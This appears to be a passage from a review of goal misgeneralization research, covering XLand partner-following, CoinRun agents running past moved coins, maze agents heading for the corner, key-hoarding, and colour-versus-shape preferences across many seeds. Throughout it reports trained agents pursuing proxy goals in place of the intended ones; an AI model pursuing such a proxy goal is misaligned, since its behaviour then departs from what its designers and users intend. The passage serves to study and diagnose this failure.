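The agent could have learned to visit the spheres in the correct order, to visit them in the order the partner shows, or to stay close to the partner. It continued the sequence after the partner disappeared, which is evidence against the third goal, because an agent with only that goal would have no reason to continue alone. The first two goals earned the same reward whenever the partner was there, since the partner always followed the correct order.

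In the test with the misleading partner, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present throughout. They wrote that an agent with the intended goal would follow the partner to the first two spheres, receive a penalty at the second, and then start exploring to find the correct order. Following the partner at the beginning is compatible with either goal, so only the agent's behavior after the penalty can distinguish them. The actual agent kept following the partner after the penalty.

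This is strong evidence that the agent wasn't using its rewards to find the correct order, but weaker evidence about what it was doing instead. Because the partner never left during the test, an agent copying the partner's order would take the same path as one that was only staying close to the partner. A tester could distinguish the two by having the misleading partner disappear halfway through, as partners did in training. An agent that copies the order should then continue the wrong sequence alone.

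The agent may instead have been pursuing the correct order but relying on a partner that had never been wrong. The penalties should have corrected this, provided the agent could learn from them. Running the agent without a partner would test whether it can find the order by trial and error, and so whether the failure meets Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. The agent was also trained to predict the partner's position. It received no reward just for following the partner, but this additional training may have made following the partner easier than interpreting the rewards.

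The team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners, so that it would learn whom to copy. If that worked, misleading partners would no longer be new to the agent, so a tester would need another way to tell the goals apart.

### Later generated worlds

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, extended XLand with rules that transform objects. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a new object appear. The agent, called AdA, may not know all the rules, but it gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them. The team held out 1,000 tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks, plus 30 hand-written tasks for one player and 28 for several. They measured how well AdA did on its first attempt and how much it improved over later attempts.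 Given more attempts, it improved on over 80% of the 1,000 tasks.

The hand-written tasks cover different kinds of adaptation, and some also rule out a crude proxy goal. In one called Wrong Pair Disappears, an agent that sought only to trigger transformations would often destroy objects it needed, whereas AdA's score rose with practice. AdA receives both a description of its goal and its previous reward, so a tester could probe its goals more directly by displaying one goal and rewarding another. Over repeated attempts, an agent that follows the description should keep pursuing the displayed goal, while one that follows the reward should switch to the rewarded one.

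SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind agent, runs on a version of the company's Gemini model and takes instructions in ordinary language. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team tested it in settings increasingly unlike its training. They began with unfamiliar saved positions in games it had trained on, then moved to games it had never played, including ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories. They also tested it in photorealistic worlds from Genie 3, a model that generates explorable worlds from a text description or an image. They gave no scores for these worlds, but reported that SIMA 2 could navigate to particular points of interest.

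Reaching a landmark in a newly generated world is impressive navigation, but how much we can learn from it about the agent's goal depends on what else was in view. If the instruction names the only striking object around, an agent that ignores instructions and heads for striking objects will also succeed. In one of the team's demonstrations, SIMA 2 was told to go to a house "colored like a ripe tomato" and went to the red one. Asking it to go to each of the other houses on the same street would test whether it was following the instruction or just heading for the red house.

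One change to the scoring is relevant to the agent's goal. For some tasks, the SIMA Team limited how many actions the agent could take after completing the instruction, so an agent that reaches the finished state only on its way to something else will fail. Langosco and colleagues used a similar idea when they made the end wall in CoinRun permeable.

SIMA 2 can also practise without human demonstrations. Gemini proposes tasks and scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Completing the task and producing a video that Gemini scores highly are therefore another pair of candidate goals. Both lead to the same reward whenever Gemini's scores are accurate, so a tester would need tasks where the video is misleading to tell them apart.

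Work from 2026 still concentrates on capability. *Agent-World* (2026) generates practice environments for language-model agents, though not 3D worlds, and evaluates the agents on 23 benchmarks of different abilities. *Remember to be Curious* (2026) trains an agent to explore indoor spaces, then places it in two AI-generated worlds, Hobbit World and Spaceship. The agent moved along corridors, discovered doors to new spaces and had only 2 and 3 collisions in 256 steps. An agent that seeks out places it hasn't seen might behave this way, but so might one that follows open corridors. A looped corridor with a side door could distinguish the two. After one lap, the agent looking for new places should take the door, while the corridor-follower could go round again.

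Worlds generated by a learned model may also behave wrongly, a problem that hand-built games mostly avoid. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends checking whether such worlds keep their state, whether causes have consistent effects, and whether agents have learned shortcuts that work only in the generated world. These checks matter for diagnosing goals. For example, if the model drops a landmark while it is out of view, an agent that was heading there may turn round and appear to have changed goals, when in fact its target has disappeared.

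## Ruling out goals one by one in CoinRun and related games

CoinRun, unlike XLand, rewards the same thing in every level, so a tester can list a few candidate goals and design each test to rule one out.

### Moving the coin

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of the 2022 paper, Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent chose each action from the current image alone. They then put the coin at a random reachable place in each test level. They counted a failure of capability if the agent died or got stuck, and a failure of objective if it missed the coin and reached the end of the level. The agent generally ran past the coin, though it sometimes hit it by accident.

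A perfect coin-seeker would never run past a coin it could reach, so this result counts against "get the coin". A clumsy coin-seeker might miss a jump, but it would have plenty of time to turn round and try again. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, a level ends when the agent dies, gets the coin or reaches 1,000 steps.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and show what it does when it has time left. It stands at the right-hand wall and jumps repeatedly, with the coin in view behind it. This also counts against a weaker candidate goal, reaching the end of the level first and the coin second, because an agent with that goal would have no reason to stay at the wall.

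### How many coins an agent collects by accident

Accidental hits are common. Armstrong and colleagues tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. On its own, that looks like moderate success. But a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. (Their scores differ a lot from those of Langosco's group, which used a different baseline.)

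When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agents, they made the coin invisible but left it in place, so the agent could still touch it and earn the reward. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level earned almost the same reward whether or not they could see it. The invisible-coin test is a better baseline than the random program because the same policy plays both versions, with the same skill at dodging monsters, and only the coin's visibility changes.

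A baseline also helps in applying the definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the agent's reward in the new environment to be low. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward, and it isn't obvious that 59% is low. With the invisible coin as a baseline, one could call the reward in this game low if the agent would have earned as much without seeing the coin.

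Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that random play earns 3.28 points out of 10 in ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin is at the end. Keshari also trained agents for 8 million steps, far fewer than in the experiments above, and tested them in new levels. The agents averaged 5.72 points when they sampled actions from the network's probabilities. When they always took the most probable action, they averaged 3.57, which was statistically indistinguishable from random play. Each way of choosing actions makes a different policy from the same network, so a tester should report which one the agent used. The difference is likely to be smaller for a thoroughly trained agent, whose probabilities usually favor some actions more strongly.

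### Through the wall

With the coin excluded, the main candidates were reaching the end wall and moving right. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times. It went through and kept moving right every time. If the agent had a fixed probability p of stopping or turning back, the probability of never seeing it do so would be

(1 − p)¹¹⁴

which is below 5% for any p above about 2.6%. So this agent rarely stops at the wall, if it ever does.

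Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy's goal is to move right. The test rules out the goal of staying at the wall, but not the goal of touching it once. In training, the episode ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so no reward depended on what it did next. An agent whose goal was to touch the wall would achieve it on arrival and lose nothing by running on.

"Move right" is ambiguous, like the behaviour of the mouse that ends up in the corner. The agent might be trying to get as far right as possible, or it might just press right whenever it can.

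One more level could separate all three remaining goals. The agent starts on a ledge, with a crate to its right that is too high to jump over. The ledge has a gap a few steps to the agent's left, where it can drop to a lower path that runs under the ledge to the far right. A copy of the end wall stands on the other side of the gap. All of this has to be visible from the start, since the agent has no memory.

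| Candidate goal | Coin moved | Permeable wall | Prediction for the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Excluded | | |
| Stay at the end wall | Fits | Excluded | |
| Touch the end wall once | Fits | Fits | Jumps the gap to the wall |
| Get as far right as possible | Fits | Fits | Drops through the gap, then runs right |
| Press right whenever possible | Fits | Fits | Gets stuck at the crate |

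If the agent gets stuck at the crate, it may be unable to go left because its training levels rarely required it. The tester could check this by rewarding a copy of the agent for taking the lower path and seeing whether it learns to do so quickly, a test suggested by Shah and colleagues' provisional definition of capability.

### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agent's network has two outputs. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates the return the agent can expect from its current state, written V(s). During training, the critic's estimates help to judge the actor's choices. If an action takes the agent from state s to state s′ and earns reward r, the result differs from the critic's expectation by

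δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Training makes the action more likely if δ is positive and less likely if δ is negative. The actual training algorithm combines these differences over many steps. After training, the critic does not affect what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues measured the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They are cautious about these maps, which don't rule out that the coin matters a little.

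With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor kept going all 114 times. Anyone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly expected it to stop or come back. The two outputs conflicted even though they came from the same training and shared most of their network. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic had learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin, and the actor had learned to move in a direction that led to the wall.

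The equation for δ suggests how this could happen. In training, the critic's estimate rises as the agent approaches the wall, so moving right tends to give a higher δ than moving left. The episode ends at the coin, before the actor has to learn to stop. The actor can therefore learn to go right without learning anything about walls.

It may be misleading to say that the actor and critic have two different goals. The critic only makes predictions, and predicting something doesn't imply wanting it. In training, reaching the wall meant that reward was coming, so the critic's high estimate there was correct. This objection seems right for a finished agent, because only the actor affects behaviour and so only the actor has a behavioural objective.

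The critic matters more if the agent keeps learning. Suppose training continued in levels with permeable walls and no coin near the wall. Just beyond the wall, r is 0 and V(s′) is lower than V(s), so δ is negative. Training would push the actor back towards the wall, at least until the critic learned that no reward was coming there. So a network that would run through the wall if training had stopped might learn to return to it if training continued. Langosco and colleagues add that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the correct values, because the actor can diverge from the critic.

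"The agent's goal" is therefore shorthand for the goal that best describes a particular policy, with a particular way of choosing actions, in a particular set of levels. Shah and colleagues define a goal as any task that the agent's behaviour performs well in a given setting. Under this definition, an agent can have several goals at once and different goals in different settings.

### Moving a few coins during training

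Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. The more often the coin was placed at random in training, the less often the agent ran past it to the end of the level in testing. Even at 2%, the agent did this about a third as often as when the coin never moved in training.

The incentive behind this change was tiny. Suppose an agent that always runs right gets 59% of the moved coins by accident, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did. If the coin moves in 2% of training levels, the agent misses it in 41% of those, or about 0.8% of all levels. According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' result, a proxy can survive when the penalty for it is small enough, but here a penalty in fewer than 1% of levels changed most of the behaviour.

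The agents also died or got stuck more often as the coin's position varied more in training, possibly because fetching the coin took them into places that a straight run avoids. This makes the improvement harder to interpret, since an agent that dies early in the level can't run past the coin to the end. A tester could correct for this by counting only episodes in which the agent got within reach of the coin.

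Shah and colleagues varied where the coin could appear rather than how often it moved. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the test levels. That rules out the goal of running to the end whether or not the agent gets the coin. But the agent starts at the left end, so every coin was to its right. An agent that runs right and turns aside for any coin it sees would do just as well as one that searches for coins. Starting the agent in the middle of the level, with the coin out of view to its left, would distinguish the two.

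Armstrong and colleagues instead used new levels without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 levels with moved coins. It compared these with training images for which the rewards were known, and produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could then look at an example image for each and choose the coin.

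After 100,000 more training steps with the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent trained on the average of the two functions, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The agent trained on the chosen function also went back for the coin in the level where the original agent had kept jumping at the wall. The random program got the coin in 55.50% of levels, which makes these scores less impressive, but the two agents beat it by 16.20 and 9.92 percentage points, while the original agent beat it by only 3.63.

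### Cheese in the corner

Koch and colleagues ran a similar test in a maze. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. As in CoinRun, the agent went to where a visible object had always been during training, even when the object was elsewhere.

Langosco's group then trained 15 of these agents. During training, the first agent's cheese was always in the top-right corner square, the second's was somewhere in the top-right 2 × 2 squares, and so on up to 15 × 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* reports that when the cheese could be anywhere, the 1 × 1 and 2 × 2 agents didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. The 5 × 5 agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 runs in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

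That result excludes both simple candidates. An agent that always sought the cheese should have reached it nearly every time, and one that always sought the corner should almost never have reached it. The agent might still have been choosing at random, with a 71.4% chance of picking the cheese. To check, Mini and colleagues tried to predict its choices from features of the maze. Predictions based on the three distances described earlier were right in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for guessing "cheese" every time, so the choice depends at least partly on the layout.

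One of these distances, the straight line from the decision square to the cheese, helped predict the agent's choice even when the walking distance was included. An agent that planned its route perfectly would ignore the straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it, and that the agent has several goals that depend on context.

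An agent with a single goal that combines the cheese and the corner could behave much the same way in these mazes if it judged distances poorly. A tester could try to distinguish the two explanations with mazes where the cheese is always visually close but the walk to it varies in length. An agent that misjudges distance should do better in wide-open mazes, where the straight line and the walk are nearly the same length.

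The maze and CoinRun results suggest that no standard amount of variety fixes the problem. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position over the last fifth of the level was enough. The 5 × 5 region is also a fifth of the width of the largest mazes, but the agent still missed the cheese more than a quarter of the time. The experiments used different games and training methods, so they don't explain the difference.

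### Keys and chests

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the proxy matched the intended goal perfectly during training. In Keys and Chests, which Koch and colleagues adapted from a Procgen game, the proxy (collecting keys) is a necessary step towards the intended goal (opening chests), because the agent needs a key for every chest it opens. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, and the reverse in testing.

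When chests outnumber keys, every key can open a chest, so collecting every key is a good policy. The trained agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests when there were twice as many keys as chests, which made half the keys useless. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned this because it comes across keys more often than it earns reward.

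This behaviour may reduce the agent's reward very little. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, spending 40 extra steps on useless keys reduces the value of the last chest by about 4%. The agent's reward was much lower in the test levels than in training, but that comparison depends on how many chests it was possible to open in each. To measure how much reward the agent loses by pursuing the proxy, a tester would compare its score with the best possible score in the same levels.

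The agent could also be following a rule that had always worked, such as "collect all the keys, then open the chests". An agent that valued keys for their own sake would behave the same way until keys became hard to reach. To distinguish these, a tester could give the agent a key, put a chest beside it and move a spare key further and further away. If the agent had learned that one key is enough for one chest, it would open the chest immediately. If it valued keys, it would fetch the spare one up to some distance, which would indicate how much it valued them. If it followed the fixed rule, it would fetch the key however far away it was.

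The agent sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the inventory, which shows its collected keys in the top-right corner of the screen, instead of opening the remaining chests. This is hard to reconcile with a goal of having as many keys as possible, since the agent already had those keys. It fits better with a tendency to approach anything that looks like a key. But the agent may also have mistaken the pictures for keys in the maze, in which case the problem is its perception and we can infer less about its goal.

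### From shields to apples

The agents in Shah and colleagues' monster gridworld also learned to collect something useful for its own sake, but the candidate goals in this game form a spectrum. The intended goal, at one end, is to prefer shields to apples only while monsters are present. The goal at the other end is to always prefer shields. Agents in between still collect some unnecessary shields after the monsters have gone.

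The grid is 14 × 14 squares and starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. When a monster catches an agent carrying a shield, both the monster and the shield disappear. A skilled agent can therefore create the distinguishing situation itself by destroying all the monsters.

Shah and colleagues trained ten agents for each episode length, discarded the best and worst, and tested the other eight in 100 episodes of 200 steps each. The agents trained on 25-step episodes were in the middle of the spectrum, because they kept favouring shields but didn't ignore apples. The agents trained on 100 or 200 steps were close to the intended end. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. Like the invisible coin in CoinRun, the random agent provides a baseline, in this case for how many shields an agent would pick up by accident.

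"In the middle" could be made more precise. Suppose that, with no monsters left, a shield is worth w to the agent and an apple is worth 1. The intended goal has w = 0. Put a shield s steps away and an apple a steps away, and assume a discount factor of 0.9. Ignoring anything the agent could collect afterwards, it should go for the shield when

w × 0.9ˢ > 0.9ᵃ

If the agent chooses the shield when the shield is five steps nearer than the apple, but not when it is four steps nearer, w is between 0.59 and 0.66. Repeating this test for agents trained on different episode lengths would show how w depends on length. Shah and colleagues used only three lengths, so we don't know whether w falls gradually between 25 and 100 steps or drops suddenly once agents start to see worlds without monsters.

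A single number might still not capture the whole goal. The agent can see how many shields it is carrying, up to a maximum of ten, so it may value the first few and ignore the rest. Two agents could collect the same number of shields on average even if one stopped at five and the other kept a mild preference for shields throughout. To tell them apart, a tester would repeat the choice between a shield and an apple, starting each agent with a different number of shields each time.

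## Testing colour against shape across many agents and object pairs

In CoinRun and the corner maze, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which appeared at a random spot in each maze so that its location gave no clue. They then tested whether the agent would go to a yellow gem, which matched the line's colour, or a red line, which matched its shape. The agent went to the gem in 89% of the 102 runs they counted. They interpreted this as a preference for colour over shape, and reported that the behaviour was consistent across several training runs.

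Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 more agents and found that whether they went for colour or shape depended on the colour of the line in the test, and partly on chance in training. The earlier result would settle which goal the agent had learned only if "reach something yellow" and "reach a line" were the only candidates.

### Retraining the agent a hundred times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already fixed two problems by using redrawn objects and small mazes. The lines had often vanished from the agent's view, and the original red line had contained a few stray yellow pixels. The smaller mazes also cut the time to train an agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so the researchers could repeat the experiment many times.

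They trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels, recording which object it reached first and how many steps it took.

The step count serves to identify incompetent agents. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while one moving at random took 96. Even the random agent usually reached an object before time ran out, so recording only which object each agent reached first would make it look like a capable agent with no preference.

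Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often a capable agent touches an object by accident. They put a yellow line in the maze with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time on its way to the line. An agent that wants only one of two objects will therefore reach it first in about 80% of levels, so they treat 80% as a full preference. A figure well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object. Some agents trained on a red line went above 80% when the alternative was a blue or green line, possibly because they took those lines for walls.

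Given the red line and the yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, the agents went for the gem again, though some of them navigated much worse.

A simple preference for colour over shape can't explain this. Green is no more yellow than red is, so an agent looking for something yellow should have ignored the green line too.

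### Three colour channels

The network receives an image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue light. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green channels and zero in the blue, so the yellow line on a black background is visible in both red and green. An agent can learn to find the line in either channel and do equally well in training.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that this arbitrary choice of channel explains most of the behaviour. Suppose an agent looks for a line in one channel and, if there isn't one, goes to whatever else is visible there. On a black background, the candidate goals then make these predictions:

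| Candidate goal | Red line or yellow gem | Green line or yellow gem | Red line or green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything yellow | Gem | Gem | No preference |
| Any line | Red line | Green line | No preference |
| A line in the red channel | Red line | Gem | Red line |
| A line in the green channel | Gem | Green line | Green line |

An agent that chooses the gem over the red line could be looking for something yellow or for a line in the green channel. Distinguishing these two goals requires testing the other pairings. An agent that uses the green channel would seem to prefer colour when offered a red line and shape when offered a green one, although its goal is the same in both tests.

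Far more of the first 100 agents chose the green line over the gem than chose the red line over it, although the table treats red and green symmetrically. The researchers suspected the background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the channels and can make an object harder to see in one channel than another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they were using both channels.

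If the channel explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line is probably using the green channel, where the red line is invisible, so it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a regression across the 100 agents and got an R² of 0.56, a weaker fit than they had expected. The first preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the second, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.75.

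One agent clearly broke the pattern: it preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The researchers suggest that it may have learned the shape of the line and had a weaker preference for green.

Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible in only one channel, and expected them all to generalise in the same way. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so the choice of channel can't account for the split, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they don't know what does. Perhaps some agents had learned the shape, while others avoided the yellow line because of its green component, which the target never had. Offering the agents a red line and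 a red gem would test the first possibility, and offering them a red line and a yellow line would test the second.

So the channel explanation is incomplete, but it accounts for much more than "colour over shape" does.

### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, which gives the agents more ways to learn the same task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

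Agent-439 (agents are named after their random seeds) was the only one of the 512 that navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Two agents didn't prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another agent navigated well until the maze contained two white lines. Agent-2875 did worse than an agent moving at random when each of the two lines was visible in only one channel, and it strongly preferred purple lines.

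Searching through this many results will turn up some oddities that are due to chance. With 1,000 levels per pair, the standard error on a preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points, so a strong preference like Agent-439's is far too large to be noise. Agent-6406 slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple, and purple to cyan, but all three preferences were close to even, and the researchers think this cycle is almost certainly a statistical artefact.

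If about 1 agent in 512 turns out like Agent-439, a team that trains ten agents has a 98% chance of never seeing one. The rate is a rough guess, since it comes from a single agent.

### Runs, seeds and a list of goals

The 89% in the original test has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, based on its 102 runs. More runs with the same agent would narrow the margin, but they wouldn't show how another agent would behave after identical training. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which studies how stable models' behaviour is under reinforcement learning, treats each training run as the unit of analysis, so it doesn't count repeated responses from one model as separate training runs.

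Differences between seeds can be large in other experiments too. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), agents on an 8 × 8 grid performed similarly in training, but their success rates in evaluation ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives with three seeds each. For one objective, the effect was positive with two seeds and negative with the third, and results varied more between runs than between objectives.

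The disagreement between agents appeared only when Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested many agents on several object pairs. Retraining alone would not have corrected the original reading, since Langosco and colleagues trained several agents and all of them went for the gem. Even among 100 agents, nearly all make the same choice when tested with the red line. Testing a single agent with the green line would not have been enough either, because it would have looked like a straightforward line-seeker or gem-seeker, depending on its seed.

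A test can only distinguish between goals that somebody has listed. A person looking at the maze would naturally list "reach something yellow" and "reach a line", because people don't see the red and green in yellow separately. The agent receives red and green as separate channels, so "reach a line in the green channel" was also a candidate from the beginning, but nobody had thought of it.

### All 276 pairs

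A tester who offers the agent many pairs of objects and looks for patterns afterwards can rely less on having the right list of candidate goals. Brown and Young did this with 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes.

The training objects were black, red or blue, and shaped like a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring, which makes 12 combinations. One agent trained on each. Copies of these 12 agents then each trained on a second object, chosen from the eight red and black ones, which gave 96 two-stage agents. Blue was left out of the second stage because it would have mirrored red, since each is visible in a single channel. The rest of the 298 agents trained in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward. Each stage lasted 3 million steps, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step.

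For testing, Brown and Young added a colour (green) and two shapes (a circle and a hollow diamond) that had never been part of a goal. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, which form 276 pairs (24 × 23 / 2). With 100 episodes per pair, each agent played 27,600 episodes, and all the agents together played about 8.2 million. Ranking 24 objects would take far fewer comparisons if the agents' choices were perfectly consistent, but testing every pair makes it possible to check whether they are.

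In each stage, training had rewarded the agents only for reaching one specific object. This did not determine how they would choose between two unfamiliar objects, so there was no particular reason to expect consistency.

### Turning choices into scores

To check, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which are best known for ranking chess players. Each object A gets a score V_A, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

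P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose an agent's scores are 200 for a cross, 100 for a ring and 0 for a diamond. It should then choose the cross over the ring and the ring over the diamond 64% of the time each, which is odds of 1.78 to 1. The 200-point difference between the cross and the diamond is the sum of these two 100-point differences, so the odds multiply. The agent should choose the cross over the diamond at odds of 1.78 × 1.78, or 3.16 to 1, which is 76% of the time.

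An agent can fail this condition even if it ranks the objects consistently. If it chose the cross over the diamond only 55% of the time, its order of preference would still be cross, ring, diamond, but no set of scores would reproduce all three percentages. If it chose the diamond over the cross 64% of the time, its preferences would form a circle. The best-fitting scores would then rate all three objects equally and predict 50% for every pair, which would be wrong for every pair.

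To account for episodes in which the agent reaches neither object, Brown and Young treat "neither" as another competitor and set its score at zero. In the earlier example, the agent reaches the cross in 10 of 100 episodes, the ring in 5 and neither in 85. The cross beats the ring by 2 to 1 but loses to "neither" by 8.5 to 1. From this pair alone, the cross would score about −372 and the ring about −492. The 120-point gap shows a preference for the cross, while the negative scores show that the agent doesn't usually pursue either object. Most of the real agents' scores were negative on average, because the agents ignored most of the objects.

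To test the scores, Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores on three groups and used them to predict the fourth. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

That figure leaves out near-ties, where the two objects' shares of the choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. This is reasonable, because neither answer would mean much in those cases, but it raises the accuracy. Some of the remaining errors may also be due to noise in the data. The cross and ring pair in the example counts as a clear preference even though it rests on 15 episodes, and an agent with no preference would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

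### Crosses, colours and earlier training

To find which features the agents favoured, Brown and Young averaged each agent's scores over all objects that shared a feature, such as being red or cross-shaped.

Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem had suggested, but the preference varied with the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses influenced agents' choices in new mazes the most, and black the least. The maze walls were also black, so agents trained on black objects relied on shape.

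These results probably also depend on the type of network. Brown and Young used a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, and earlier research had found that such networks tend to classify objects by shape. But the agents trained on the yellow line also had convolutional networks, with a different design and much smaller images. The question of "colour or shape" probably has no general answer, even for maze agents.

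Earlier training had lasting effects. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses, but it still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, more so than an agent trained only on the red cross. This makes sense because no blue diamonds appeared in the second stage, so that stage didn't penalise the agent for being drawn to them.

When the two training objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red highly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The first agent could already find the red cross by its colour, so it had little need to learn the shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably. Brown and Young saw no strong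 effect of order when the two objects had no features in common.

This means a tester can't identify all of an agent's candidate goals from its latest reward function alone, because the agent may still be pursuing something it learned to value in an earlier stage.

Each of these agents comes from a single random seed, which Brown and Young acknowledge as a limitation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found variation between seeds, so it is risky to draw strong conclusions from any one agent, such as the one trained on a red diamond. The averages are more reliable because many agents shared each colour, shape and order of training.

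### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from only the list of objects it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change those numbers.

In the simulation, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, so the value of a red cross is the value of red plus the value of crosses. The agent is more likely to choose objects with higher values, according to the same kind of formula as the Elo scores, and "neither" has a value of zero. Each stage of training raises the goal object's value until it approaches a fixed target. The increase is divided between the object's features according to how quickly the agent learns about each one.

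Suppose the target is 1, every feature starts at 0, and agents learn about red and diamonds equally fast but about crosses twice as fast. (Brown and Young estimated rates of 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which are roughly in these proportions.) Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond 0.5 each. If the next stage uses a red cross, the cross is already worth 0.5 because it's red. Only 0.5 remains to be learned, of which two thirds goes to the cross shape and one third to red.

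| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

This small calculation reproduces all the effects of earlier training described above. After the red cross stage, diamonds keep their value of 0.50, and red rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Crosses reach only 0.33, half the value they would have for an agent trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order of training doubles the value of crosses.

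The full model also allows for confusion between features, where learning to value one changes the value of another. Its 57 parameters cover the learning rates, the confusions, the starting value and the target. Brown and Young fitted these to the preference data and used the same values for all 298 agents, so in the model, agents' preferences differ only because their training histories differ.

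Prediction error here is how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, so lower is better. Guessing that each outcome was equally likely gave an error of 0.368. Scores fitted separately to each agent's choices gave 0.092, the best possible result for any model of this kind. Latent policy gradients gave 0.151, closing nearly four fifths of the gap between those two figures. A version that used only the last stage of training did clearly worse, at 0.204.

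A stricter test was to fit the model only to agents with one stage of training and then predict the preferences of agents with two. The error was 0.185, about half that of guessing, so the model had captured something about how goals build up during training. But on the complete data, a version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's. Order does affect preferences, but it accounts for little of the overall variation.

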